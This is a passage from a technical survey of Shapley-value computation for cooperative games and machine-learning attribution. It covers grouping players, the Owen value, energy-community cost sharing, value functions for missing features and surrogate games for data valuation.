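The summed value also takes less computation than Jullum and colleagues suggest, because it can be estimated without estimating each member's value. Lee and colleagues start from the group's proportional share of the total. They then estimate, for each coalition size, how much more a coalition gains from an additional group member than from an additional outsider. For a group that makes up a fixed fraction of the players, the number of evaluations grows only slightly faster than n. Estimating each member's value separately and adding the results would take roughly n² evaluations for the same guaranteed accuracy. Their result assumes that individual players matter less as coalitions grow, which is reasonable for training data but not for a project that needs every player. The quotient game still takes much less computation when there are only a few groups.

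### How the partition moves credit

In the three-player game, every merger of two players benefits the one left out:

| Player left separate | Value when separate | Shapley value in the original game | Grouped value of the other two | Summed value of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.5 | 8 | 6.5 | 7 |
| B | 6.5 | 6 | 8.5 | 9 |
| C | 1.5 | 1 | 13.5 | 14 |

If the players are owners of data and can choose the groups, they can exploit such shifts. Suppose two companies hold equally good data, and either company's data is enough to earn the full 12. Each gets 6. If one company splits into three subsidiaries, each with enough data on its own, there are four equal players and the company collects 9. Lee and colleagues call this a shell company attack. They prove that splitting raises a group's expected total when the average worth v̄(s) of s data points has a positive third difference:

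$$\bar v(s+3)-3\bar v(s+2)+3\bar v(s+1)-\bar v(s)>0$$

This condition is common when accuracy levels off as the amount of data increases.

They tested the attack on an image generator trained on 30 logos from each of four brands. Splitting the Google and Sprite images into groups of 20 and 10 substantially raised both brands' royalty shares. The two brands together then received more than Vodafone for images generated from a request for a Vodafone logo. The summed values stayed stable.

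Partitions can change conclusions even if nobody is trying to cheat. Lee and colleagues divided 442 diabetes patients by sex, age, body mass index and combinations of these, then added up the grouped values for each age band. The young, middle and old bands each ranked first under at least one partition, although the young always ranked first by summed value.

The summed value is immune to regrouping only because it takes the individual data points as fixed. Knudsen and Østerdal note that players often already represent groups, such as labour unions or nations, so the "original" game may itself be a quotient game. They prove that no rule that treats players alike can rule out gains from both merging and splitting, even when restricted to games in which some division gives every coalition at least what it could earn alone. Someone who can split or paraphrase a data point could therefore still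 manipulate a summed value. Grouping can prevent manipulation or enable it, depending on who chooses the groups. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) proposes clustering related data and valuing the clusters as a defence against such splitting and paraphrasing.

### Finding groups that do not interact

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping model features by meaning or statistical dependence, and comparing several partitions. In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (2021), Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues cluster features using a measure that also detects non-linear dependence. Conditional and marginal value functions, two common ways of handling absent features, give the same quotient game if the resulting groups are independent. But independent groups can still interact in the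 model.

Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, look for interactions in the value function itself. With v(∅) = 0, their method treats two sets of players, X and Y, as interacting if

$$|v(X\cup Y)-v(X)-v(Y)|>\varepsilon$$

The algorithm first tests whether one player interacts with all the others taken together. If so, it repeatedly halves the set of others to find the players responsible, adds them to the group, and tests the larger group against the rest. The number of tests grows roughly as n log n. If no interaction terms cross the final groups, each group's grouped value and summed value both equal its worth alone, so it doesn't matter which is used.

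Sivill and Flach tested the method on three formulas with seven features each. It found the correct groups every time and had an average error of zero, while the errors of the Shapley values ranged from 0.34 to 1.14. But they counted a feature's value as correct only if it equalled the value of its whole group. For the product 2ab with a = b = 1, the "correct" value by this standard is 2 for each feature, although the total is also 2. The Shapley values of 1 and 1 add up to the total but count as errors. The test therefore shows that the method can find groups, but it doesn't show that the Shapley values are wrong.

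In the three-player game, the method first finds that A interacts with B, then that the group AB interacts with C. It therefore puts all three players in one group worth 15, which is correct but doesn't show how much each player contributed. Sivill and Flach acknowledge this limitation for models that do not separate into parts.

Raising the threshold ε makes the groups smaller, but the method then ignores some interactions. With ε = 4, it stops at AB and C, worth 12 and 0, and leaves the remaining 3 unassigned. In tests on real diabetes data, the method's values missed the total by 0.017 to 0.021 on average, compared with 0.004 for KernelSHAP. Sivill and Flach attribute this largely to the method's sensitivity to ε. The method's check for interactions can also miss those that cancel out. If A had an interaction term of 2 with B and −2 with C, and there were no other interactions, comparing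 A with BC would show no interaction, and the method would wrongly leave A on its own.

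## Dividing a group's credit and merging similar players

When B and C act as a single player in the three-player game, they receive a joint 6.5, which they must then divide. An equal split gives each 3.25, although C contributes much less than B. In 1977, Guillermo Owen proposed a rule that takes each member's contributions into account.

### The Owen value

Like the Shapley value, the Owen value averages marginal contributions over joining orders, but it uses only the orders in which the members of each group arrive one directly after another. As Wiese (2010) explains in *Applied cooperative game theory*, k groups can arrive in k! orders, and this number is multiplied by the number of ways to order the members within each group. With B and C in one group and A alone, four orders remain:

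| Joining order | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 8.5 | 5.75 | 0.75 |

The other two orders drop out because A arrives between B and C. Collecting the orders that put the same players before i gives

$$\mathrm{Ow}_i=\sum_{H}\sum_{T\subseteq G\setminus\{i\}}\frac{h!\,(k-h-1)!}{k!}\cdot\frac{t!\,(g-t-1)!}{g!}\,\bigl[v(Q_H\cup T\cup\{i\})-v(Q_H\cup T)\bigr]$$

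where G is player i's group, with g members, H is any set of h other groups, Q_H contains all their members, and T is any set of t fellow members of G. If every player forms a separate group, or all players are in one group, this is the Shapley value.

The Owen value splits each interaction term equally among the groups it involves, and then splits each group's share equally among its players in that interaction. The term for ABC is 3, of which A gets 1.5 and B and C get 0.75 each, whereas the Shapley value gives each of the three players 1. Grouping therefore lowers the values of B and C by 0.25 each, which is their group's loss of 0.5 split equally. As with grouped values, interactions between two players cause no difference from the Shapley value.

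An equal split is simpler but violates the null-player axiom. If ABC were worth only 12, C would be a null player and the group's value would be 5. The Owen value would give all of it to B, while an equal split would give C half. The two-step Shapley value, which Miroshnikov and colleagues discuss, is one intermediate rule. It gives members their Shapley values in the game played within the group alone, then splits the rest of the group's value equally. In the original game, that is 2 + 2.25 = 4.25 for B and 2.25 for C. An equal split is appropriate when the members are interchangeable, or when they have agreed to share equally whatever they contribute.

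### When the Owen value is the right answer

In Owen's model, groups first bargain with each other as single players, and the members of each group then bargain over its share. According to *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025), part of a group can base its claim on what it could achieve with other groups and without the rest of its members, but it can deal only with whole groups.

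In the example, B could leave C out and bargain with A alone. A and B are worth 4 and 2 separately and 12 together, so B would get 5. C would get 0 from bargaining with A alone, and B and C together get 6.5. These three amounts define a game between B and C, in which B's Shapley value is (5 + 6.5)/2 = 5.75 and C's is (0 + 1.5)/2 = 0.75.

If B and C have committed to negotiating as a group, these are the right shares. The Shapley value of the ungrouped game is then the wrong measure, because it includes the order B, A, C, in which A joins B without C, and the commitment rules that out. If someone groups B and C only to save computation, the Shapley value of the ungrouped game is still the target, and the Owen value is a different quantity.

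Labour unions are a natural application. Suppose an owner needs one worker to produce 12, and two workers are available. The owner's Shapley value is 8 and each worker's is 2, because the workers can replace each other. If the workers form a union, the owner gets 6 and each worker gets 3. *The Economics of First-Contract Mediation* (Dobbelaere, 2013) studies the non-binding mediation that British Columbia has offered for first collective agreements since 1993. In the paper's model, the resulting wages and profits equal the Owen values of the game with a union.

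Players may also choose their groups strategically. Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, use each player's value in a given set of groups to study which groups would form and remain stable. In the three-player game, any two players who form a group lose 0.25 each, so no pair would want to form one.

### Groups within groups

Groups can contain smaller groups, such as households within streets within towns. Winter (1989) extends the Owen value to this case in *A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation*. The joining orders must then keep the members of each group together at every level.

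The partition method in the Python library SHAP applies this idea to a tree that repeatedly divides the players in two. At each split, it calculates what each half contributes with and without the other half, averages the two, and repeats the calculation within each half. The tree that separates A from BC and then B from C gives 8.5, 5.75 and 0.75. According to SHAP's documentation, the method "computes Shapley values recursively" and the results are Owen values. The results generally differ from the Shapley values of the ungrouped game.

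The number of evaluations depends on the shape of the tree. For a balanced tree, it grows with the square of the number of players. With 64 players, a balanced tree needs 2,732 evaluations, while the exact Shapley value needs 2^64, or about 10^19. If the tree splits off one player at a time, the method needs all 2^n coalitions of n players, as many as the exact value.

The tree's shape also affects the shares. Suppose eight players are all needed to produce 100, so their contributions are identical. A balanced tree gives each of them 12.5, which is the Shapley value. A tree that splits off one player at a time gives 50 to the first player, 25 to the second, and about 0.8 to each of the last two.

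With a limited budget, the partition method may stop before it reaches individual players. In the example, it could assign 6.5 to BC without evaluating B and C separately. Spreading this credit evenly would give each player 3.25, so stopping early can replace their Owen values with an equal split. SHAP's *Partition explainer* describes shared credit as reasonable for adjacent parts of an image or text but often undesirable for tabular data. With an unlimited budget, the library's exact, permutation and partition methods all return the same values for a given tree. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* describes a newer method that gives users more control over the hierarchy.

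For images, *ShapBPT* (2026) replaces the library's fixed hierarchy with one based on the image. If the branches follow object boundaries, the method has to divide fewer of them to locate the important regions, and *ShapBPT* reports much faster convergence. But changing the hierarchy also changes the values that the method converges to, so faster convergence does not mean that it approximates the Shapley values of individual pixels more accurately.

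### Sampling Owen values

Computing Owen values exactly can still require too many evaluations. For 50 players in five groups of ten, it requires evaluating 81,792 different coalitions. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 200 features in 30 groups, where the groups alone form about a billion coalitions.

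One can instead sample joining orders by shuffling the groups and then the members within each group. As with ordinary joining orders, the estimate is unbiased and the shares add up to the correct total. Pairing each order with its reverse also works, because reversing an order keeps every group together.

Kotsiopoulos and colleagues sample marginal contributions directly. For each one, they draw a set of other groups and a set of the player's fellow group members. In their application, the worth of a coalition is a model's average prediction when the absent features take values from a background dataset. Averaging over 10,000 records for each of 10,000 sampled coalitions would take 100 million pairs of predictions. They instead draw one record with each coalition, which takes only 10,000 pairs. The estimate remains unbiased, and its error still shrinks in proportion to one over the square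 root of the number of samples.

The similarly named "Owen sampling" estimates the ordinary Shapley value. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) named it after Owen because it uses another of his results, which gives the Shapley value as an average over the players' probability of being present. *TN-SHAP-G* also uses this average.

### Counting coalitions by type

In many games, some players are identical. If four households use exactly the same amount of electricity at the same times, a coalition's cost depends on how many of them it contains, not on which ones. Merging identical players means counting coalitions by type while still treating every member as a separate player.

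With K classes of n_1, …, n_K players, there are (n_1 + 1) × … × (n_K + 1) types of coalition. For 200 households in four classes of 50, this is 51^4, or about 6.8 million, instead of 2^200. Let v(s) be the worth of a coalition with s_j members of each class j, and let s be its total size. Each member of class k then has the Shapley value

$$\phi_k=\frac1n\sum_{s_1,\dots,s_K}\frac{\binom{n_k-1}{s_k}\prod_{j\neq k}\binom{n_j}{s_j}}{\binom{n-1}{s}}\,\bigl[v(\mathbf s+\mathbf e_k)-v(\mathbf s)\bigr]$$

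where **e**_k adds one member of class k. The fraction is the probability that s players drawn at random from the other n − 1 have this composition. By symmetry, one calculation serves the whole class, and the result is exact if its members are identical. Shapley's landlord with identical peasants is a simple case, with one class of a single player and another containing everyone else.

With the owner and two workers, counting by type reduces the eight coalitions to six and still gives the Shapley values, 8 for the owner and 2 for each worker. Treating the workers as a group reduces the coalitions to four but changes the values to 6 for the owner and 3 for each worker.

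### When players are only similar

Merging players who are similar but not identical introduces two errors. The first is that every member of a class gets the same share. Suppose we treat A and B as one type and replace the worth of each coalition with the average over coalitions with the same mix of types. Then A, B, AC and BC are each worth 3, and the shares of A, B and C become 7, 7 and 1 instead of 8, 6 and 1. The class total and C's share are still correct, but A loses 1 to B. When worths are averaged this way, linearity and symmetry guarantee that each member gets the average of the members' true shares.

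Calculating those averages requires the worths of all the original coalitions, so in practice one averages the players' characteristics instead. This causes the second error, because a player with average characteristics generally has a different worth from the players' average.

Three households each contribute one unit of wind power by day and one by night to a shared supply. In each period, they pay 1 for every unit of demand that the supply cannot meet. X and Z each use two units by day, and Y uses two at night. Each household would pay 1 alone. X and Z together would pay 2, Y with either of them would pay nothing, and all three together pay 1. The Shapley values are charges of 2/3 each for X and Z and −1/3 for Y, who earns a credit for balancing the others' demand.

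If we put X and Y in one class, the average household uses one unit in each period and pays nothing alone. X and Y are then charged 0 and Z is charged 1. X and Y should pay 1/3 between them, so averaging also moves that 1/3 to Z, which is outside the class. The total of 1 is still correct, because two average households have the same combined demand as X and Y. The 2e bound for surrogates applies here too, with e as the largest change in any coalition's cost. But the differences within a class do not disappear as the community grows.

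### Energy communities of up to 200 households

In *Efficient Methods for Approximating the Shapley Value for Asset Sharing*, Cremers, Robu and colleagues (2023) merged similar households. The communities they studied share a wind turbine and a battery, and a coalition's cost is its annual spending on these assets and on grid electricity. Calculating this cost once requires simulating the battery over 17,520 half-hour periods.

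In one test, they divided 200 British households into small and large consumers. In another, they clustered 5,251 London households by the shape of their consumption on winter weekdays and used four of the nine clusters: households with an evening peak, households that use electricity throughout the day, households with a morning and an evening peak, and "night owls", about 1 per cent of the sample. They then built communities from copies of each class's average profile and calculated exact Shapley values by counting types.

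They used these values to test a new approximation, the stratified expected value. For each household i, the method creates a fictitious household with the average demand of all the others, and calculates

$$\mathrm{SEV}_i=\frac1n\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\bigl[c(j\text{ average households and }i)-c(j\text{ average households})\bigr]$$

where c is the cost. It then multiplies all the results by the same factor so that they sum to the community's actual cost.

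The method assumes that a household adds the same cost when it joins j average households as it does, on average, when it joins j randomly chosen ones. The assumption is exact for j = 0, and for j = n − 1, where the average households have the same total demand as the real ones. In between, it can be wrong. In the example with X, Y and Z, X adds a cost of 1 when it joins one average household. But it adds −1 when it joins Y and 1 when it joins Z, so the true average is 0. The method charges X, Y and Z 1, −1/3 and 1 before rescaling, and 0.6, −0.2 and 0.6 afterwards. Y's charge was exact before rescaling, because X and Z are identical, but rescaling made it wrong.

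Cremers and colleagues compared the method with adaptive sampling, which draws more coalitions of the sizes where a household's marginal cost varies most. They used 1,000 samples per household. The average errors over communities of 10 to 200 households, as percentages of the exact Shapley value, were:

| Composition of the community | Stratified expected value | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|
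| 90% small consumers, 10% large | 0.034 | 0.111 |
| 80% small consumers, 20% large | 0.029 | 0.093 |
| Four profiles, 70/10/10/10 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
| Four profiles, 30/30/30/10 | 0.034 | 0.028 |

Both methods were very accurate for these communities. A simpler method, which charges households in proportion to what each adds to the cost of all the others, was off by about 5 per cent for large consumers in the smallest communities. Its error fell below 1 per cent in communities of more than 100 households.

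Part of the new method's advantage over sampling comes from the rescaling, which Cremers and colleagues did not apply to the sampled charges. In the community of 200 with 10 per cent large consumers, the sampled charges sum to about £28 more than the actual cost of £57,652, and rescaling them would have roughly halved their average error.

For 100 different households, the new method calculates 10,000 marginal costs and adaptive sampling calculates 100,000, or ten times as many. For 200 households, the figures are 40,000 and 200,000, so sampling calculates only five times as many. At 1,000 households, both methods calculate the same number unless sampling needs more draws per household. Sampling could also use a tenth as many draws, which would roughly triple the random error, to about 0.35 per cent in the worst case in the table. That may be accurate enough for an electricity bill.

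However, the new method has practical advantages. It gives the same result every time, so members can check their bills, and identical households pay the same amount. For each household, it needs only the total consumption of the others, which helps protect their privacy. But its error is systematic, and running the method for longer does not reduce it.

### What the benchmark can test

The benchmark is exact only for the clustered communities, in which all members of a class are copies of an average household. It doesn't measure the error for the real households, because averaging has smoothed out their individual peaks. This matters especially for the stratified expected value, which also replaces households with averages. That method should do well when most households are alike, and it was most accurate when 70 per cent had the same profile.

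Comparing 20 real households with a clustered version of the same 20 would have shown directly how much the clustering matters. This test was feasible, because exact Shapley values for 20 real households require about 1 million cost calculations, fewer than the 1.3 million types of coalition in the clustered community of 200 with the 70/10/10/10 composition. Cremers and colleagues object that a method's accuracy with 20 households may not indicate its accuracy with 200, which is a good reason to test large communities as well as small ones.

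### Sampling by coalition size

Han, Morstyn and McCulloch (2019) keep every household's actual profile in *Estimation of the Shapley Value of a Peer-to-Peer Energy Sharing Game*. They use stratified sampling, which samples a household's marginal contributions separately for each coalition size and then averages over the sizes. This removes the variance caused by drawing some sizes more often than others. In the three-player game, A adds 4 to the empty coalition and 13 to BC, the only coalitions of their sizes, so only one-player coalitions need sampling. Drawing B gives an estimate of 9 and drawing C gives 7. The standard deviation is 1, compared with 2.4 for the average of three independently sampled marginal contributions.

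The method divides half its samples evenly among the coalition sizes, then gives more of the rest to the sizes whose contributions vary most. If a size has fewer coalitions than its initial allocation, the method evaluates all of them and saves the leftover samples for the second stage. This raised the largest game that Han and colleagues could compute in ten hours from fewer than 20 players to 50.

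At that size, they used 250 samples per player, so the first stage provides only two or three samples for each of the 50 coalition sizes, which is very little for estimating variability. If a player's contribution is usually zero but occasionally large, the first few samples may all be zero and show no need for more. The final estimate includes these samples, so this can bias it toward the more common value. Han and colleagues found the estimates accurate in a 16-player game, the largest they could solve exactly. For 30 players, they could only compare two sample sizes with each other, and the results were very similar.

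Clustering could also be combined with sampling. The clustered game can serve as a surrogate whose Shapley values are known exactly, and a sample of real coalitions can then be used to estimate how far those values are from the real game's. Adding this correction would restore the differences between similar households and correct the class totals, but it would also introduce some random error.

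## Replacing the value function with a cheaper one

Fitting a surrogate or grouping players reduces the number of coalitions to evaluate. When a single evaluation takes hours, even a few hundred coalitions can be too many, and an alternative is to replace v itself with a value function that is faster to evaluate. The calculation then never uses the original worths, whereas a surrogate is still fitted to them.

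Suppose C's role in the three-player game is to train A and B to work together better. To avoid observing an untrained pair, someone measures A and B after the training and records AB as worth 15 instead of 12. All the other worths are right. The Shapley values of the new game are 8.5, 6.5 and 0, so C loses all credit. A full evaluation of the new game would not restore C's credit, nor would a residual correction based on its worths.

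### Three ways to leave out a feature

When the players are the input features of a model f, the value function depends on what one fills in for the absent features. Let x be the input to explain, x_S its values for the features in S, and S̄ the set of absent features. The three main options are the baseline, marginal and conditional value functions:

$$v_{\text{base}}(S)=f(x_S,b_{\bar S}),\qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

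The baseline version replaces absent features with fixed values b, such as zeros or averages, and needs one prediction per coalition. The marginal version takes the absent features' values from real records, regardless of the present features' values, and averages the predictions. With 100 background records, it needs 100 predictions per coalition. Chen and colleagues point out that marginal Shapley values are averages of baseline Shapley values, and that they can be estimated without bias from a random sample of records.

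The conditional version averages only over records that match x on the features in S. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which few people in any dataset share. With so few matches to average over, one has to model how the features depend on each other for up to 2^n − 2 coalitions, and errors in those models bias the shares.

The marginal and conditional versions are equal if the present and absent features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined the worth of a coalition as a conditional expectation, but, as *shapr* (2025) notes, the method they proposed for computing it gives the marginal one. Olsen and Jullum think the extra computation needed for the conditional version is probably why most software uses the marginal one.

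### Two identical features

Suppose a lender's data have two columns that both record whether a customer has missed a payment. The columns always match, and half of all customers have a 1 in both. The model uses only the first column, and gives a risk score of 20 if that column contains a 1 and a score of 0 if it doesn't. For a customer with a 1 in both columns, the games are as follows.

| Columns known | Neither | First | Second | Both | Credit for first | Credit for second |
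|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Marginal | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Conditional | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |

In the marginal game, knowing the second column doesn't change the expected score, because the first column still comes from a random customer. In the conditional game, either column reveals the other, so they share the credit equally.

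If m columns are identical, each gets 1/m of the conditional credit, even if the model uses only one of them. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) tested this by adding redundant features to a malware dataset without changing the detectors. Credit moved away from the features the detectors used, closely matching the 1/m rule.

Partial correlation has a smaller effect. Suppose the prediction is βx₁, and the two features are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The marginal version gives the first feature βx₁ and the second nothing. In the conditional game, the second feature alone is worth βρx₂, so the credits are

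$$\phi_1=\beta x_1-\tfrac12\beta\rho x_2,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\beta\rho x_2$$

The difference between the versions is proportional to the correlation. If x₁ = x₂, the prediction is 10 and the model doesn't use x₂, a correlation of 0.5 gives conditional credits of 7.5 for x₁ and 2.5 for x₂, while a correlation of −0.5 gives 12.5 and −2.5. An unused feature can therefore receive positive credit in one population and negative credit in another under the same model. The malware paper proves that such reversals can occur.

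### The case for each version

The marginal version describes how the model responds to its inputs. A customer who corrects an error in the second column will get the same score, so a credit of 5 for that column could mislead them. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that does not use body mass index. The conditional version still gives that feature a lot of credit, because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model does use. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, traces the disagreement to how the two versions handle missing causal information, concludes that the conditional version is unsound from a causal perspective, and recommends the marginal one.

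The main objection to the marginal version is that it evaluates the model on impossible inputs. Suppose the lender's model also adds 40 points whenever the first column is 1 and the second is 0. No real customer has that combination, so every real customer's score stays the same. But when only the first column is known, half of the background records supply a 0 for the second, and the marginal worth rises from 20 to 40. The credits become 20 and −10, so the second column appears to lower the customer's score, even though the score does not depend on it. The conditional credits are still 5 and 5. The marginal credits describe the formula correctly, but they reflect a part of it that no real customer triggers.

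*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) argues that the conditional version is the relevant one for finding which features carry information about the prediction. The conditional version can show, for example, that a model relies on a protected characteristic through other features correlated with it.

Shapley values satisfy the axioms in both games, so the axioms don't settle the dispute. The second column is a null player in the marginal game but not in the conditional one. Ease of understanding is a separate matter. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws every absent feature independently, which makes impossible combinations even more common.

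A third option is to use causal knowledge. The asymmetric Shapley values in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) allow only coalitions that respect a known causal order. In the example, the conditional credits become 10 and 0 if the first column causes the second, and 0 and 10 if the second causes the first. However, the causal order is often unknown.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice of value function depends on the application, and reports that one version worked better for credit risk and another for biological discovery. This seems the most reasonable position, since a customer who wants a lower risk score and a biologist who wants to know which genes are informative need different quantities.

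Whether the marginal version is biased therefore depends on the target. If the target is the conditional version, the independence assumption causes an error of 5 for each column in the original example, and using more coalitions or background records does not reduce it. If the target is the model's response to changes in its inputs, the marginal version is exact and the conditional one is off by 5. An analyst who would switch to the conditional version if it took no extra computation is using the marginal version as a biased approximation.

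### The measured error under correlation

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) measured how far KernelSHAP's marginal values are from the conditional ones, which they call the true Shapley values. They evaluated every coalition in their simulations, so the errors come from the value function and not from sampling coalitions. In a linear model with three normally distributed features, KernelSHAP was accurate when the features were independent. Once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05, every method that modelled the dependence did better than KernelSHAP.

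In a test with ten skewed, heavy-tailed features and a tree-based model, KernelSHAP's average error per share was 1.182. TreeSHAP, which was supposed to account for some of the dependence between features, had an error of 1.181. The best alternative had an error of 0.199. It used similar records for coalitions of up to three features and a normal distribution for larger ones.

Aas and colleagues also explained predictions of mortgage default based on 28 features of customers' bank accounts. KernelSHAP and the new method gave similar credit to two features that were nearly independent of the rest, but very different credit to two correlated features. For one customer, the group of features that raised the risk most under the new method lowered it most under KernelSHAP. The true conditional values are unknown here, so the example shows only that the choice of value function can reverse an explanation.

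*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) found the same pattern with eight features. The independence assumption worked well when the features had little or no dependence on each other, but was often the worst option when dependence was high. Compared with the other methods, it did better with 100 training records than with 1,000, and worse with 5,000, because modelling dependence requires data.

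The study also used four real datasets, where the true conditional values are unknown. It scored each method by the average squared difference between a coalition's estimated worth and the model's full prediction. The conditional expectation minimises this score, so a lower score means a closer match to the conditional game.

| Dataset | Features | Score assuming independence | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
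| Abalone (continuous features) | 7 | 8.67 | 1.17 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Red wine | 11 | 0.145 | 0.071 |
| Census income | 14 | 0.041 | 0.026 |

The abalone features are measurements of the same animal, with an average correlation of 0.89. Even a method that computed the conditional game perfectly would score above zero, so the ratios in the table understate how much closer the best method comes to that game. But because the score uses the conditional game as its target, it would also penalise a perfectly computed marginal game.

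The marginal version is not always faster. In one simulation with eight features, it took 36 minutes of computing time, and a method that assumed normally distributed features took 37. Both spent most of that time on predictions from the original model. A method that fitted a separate regression for each coalition took under two minutes, because it rarely called the model. But for the 14 features of the census data, the most accurate method fitted 16,382 regressions, which took 35 days of computing time, compared with just over an hour for a method that assumed independent features.

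Better general-purpose predictors may make the conditional version more practical. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) replaces the separate regressions with TabPFN, a model pretrained on synthetic tables. TabPFN often outperformed existing methods, especially when the model being explained was smooth.

### Nearest neighbours in place of retraining

When the players are training examples, a common way to avoid retraining the model for every coalition is to replace it with a nearest-neighbour predictor, which needs no training. For each query, it finds the K most similar examples in the coalition and combines their labels.

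This game has exact Shapley values that are quick to compute, because an example matters only if it is among the K nearest. Suppose K = 1, and a coalition is worth 1 if its nearest example has the right label and 0 otherwise. Number the n examples from nearest to farthest, and let u_i be 1 if example i has the right label and 0 if not. Examples i and i + 1 can make different contributions only to coalitions without any of the i − 1 nearer examples, which leads to the rule

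$$\phi_n=\frac{u_n}{n},\qquad \phi_i=\phi_{i+1}+\frac{u_i-u_{i+1}}{i}$$

For a K-nearest-neighbour classifier with K = 1, if the nearest of three examples is right, the second wrong and the third right, their Shapley values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. Once the examples are sorted by distance, a single pass gives all the values. Jia and colleagues showed in 2019 that this works for any K, as long as all K neighbours count equally.

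Exact Shapley values are harder to compute when nearer examples count more, because the prediction is a weighted average and the total weight in its denominator varies between coalitions. For regression, the best exact algorithm took time of order n^K until *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (Lyu and Peng, 2026) introduced a faster one. Let A be the total weight of the K nearest examples, and R the weighted sum of their differences from the correct answer. The squared error is then R²/A². Sets of neighbours with the same A share a denominator, so the algorithm can add up their R² and divide once. In one of the paper's examples, four pairs have A = 3 and values of R of 0, 5, −4 and 1, so their squared errors sum to 42/9. The algorithm updates these sums without listing the sets, and its running time is proportional to n for a fixed K and a fixed number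 of possible weights.

The algorithm requires weights on a grid. Rounding continuous weights to eight levels changes the game slightly, and the resulting rankings had an average correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.96 with the unrounded ones. A second algorithm avoids rounding and guarantees that every value is within a chosen tolerance, although the proof assumes exact arithmetic. With 100,000 examples, both algorithms took 8.5 seconds per query. Sampling joining orders for the same time produced rankings with a correlation of only 0.34 with the exact ones when averaged over 10 queries, and 0.64 over 100. But sampling was just as good at finding examples with corrupted labels.

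These guarantees and comparisons all concern the nearest-neighbour game. If the actual model is a neural network or a linear regression, its game is still different. For example, a distant outlier can tilt a regression line more than any other data point, but it affects a nearest-neighbour prediction only when few closer examples are present, so the nearest-neighbour game would understate its influence. Measuring similarity with features from a pretrained network is a common way to bring the two games closer, but it doesn't make them equal.

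### A stand-in for retraining image generators

*SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to artists, brands and other contributors whose images train an image generator. In the original game, a coalition's value is found by training a generator on only that coalition's images and scoring its output, for example for visual quality. The replacement avoids further training by using the generator trained on everyone's images and prompting it only with the names or labels of the coalition's members, in proportion to how often they occur in the data.

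This assumes that the images generated for one contributor's prompts hardly change when the other contributors' data are removed. The assumption fails if contributors help each other. An artist whose paintings teach the generator to draw landscapes may improve the images it produces in other artists' styles. The stand-in still counts that improvement when it values coalitions without the artist, so the artist loses credit, just as C does when someone measures A and B after C has trained them.

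SurrogateSHAP evaluates a sample of coalitions in the stand-in game v̂, fits a tree surrogate f to the results, and returns the exact Shapley values of f. By linearity, the total error has two parts:

$$\|\phi(f)-\phi(v)\|\le\underbrace{\|\phi(f-\hat v)\|}_{\text{surrogate part}}+\underbrace{\|\phi(\hat v-v)\|}_{\text{stand-in part}}$$

Evaluating more coalitions can reduce the surrogate part but does not affect the stand-in part. Lu and colleagues prove that if the images change little and the score is not too sensitive to such changes, the stand-in's worths are within some e of the originals. The stand-in part is then at most 2e per share.

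To test how closely the stand-in matched retraining, they trained generators for 100 coalitions from each of three datasets. They also trained a second generator for each coalition with a different random seed, because retraining does not reproduce a coalition's worth exactly. The errors below are root mean squared errors divided by the range of worths.

| Dataset | Error of a second training run | Error of the stand-in | Minutes to train | Minutes for the stand-in |
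|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20 (small photographs) | 0.053 | 0.071 | 234 | 11 |
| ArtBench (paintings) | 0.082 | 0.124 | 129 | 11 |
| Fashion products | 0.116 | 0.265 | 105 | 35 |

On CIFAR-20, the stand-in was almost as accurate as retraining. It was much less accurate on the fashion products, where it also saved the least time. For the paintings and fashion products, "training" means fine-tuning an existing generator, so these results do not show how well the stand-in would match training from scratch. Another shortcut, which briefly fine-tunes a reduced version of the generator for each coalition, was slower and less accurate than the stand-in on all three datasets.

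These are errors in the worths, and the errors in the shares could be larger or smaller. Lu and colleagues compared their estimates with exact Shapley values only in synthetic ten-player games. These games used no stand-in, so they tested only the surrogate. For the real datasets, they ranked new coalitions by the sum of their members' shares and compared this ranking with the one from retrained generators. The rank correlations ranged from 0.32 for the diversity of the fashion images to 0.80 for one measure of quality on CIFAR-20. Since sums of shares ignore interactions, even exact Shapley values might not give a correlation of 1.

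In a medical example, a generator trained on skin images from ten hospitals had learned a spurious correlation of 0.21 between sex and melanoma. SurrogateSHAP identified one hospital as the main source, and retraining without its images reduced the correlation to almost zero. Removing instead the hospital with the strongest correlation in its own data reduced it only to 0.11. The retraining result is good evidence that SurrogateSHAP found the right hospital, but it tests only one marginal contribution, not the Shapley values of all ten hospitals.

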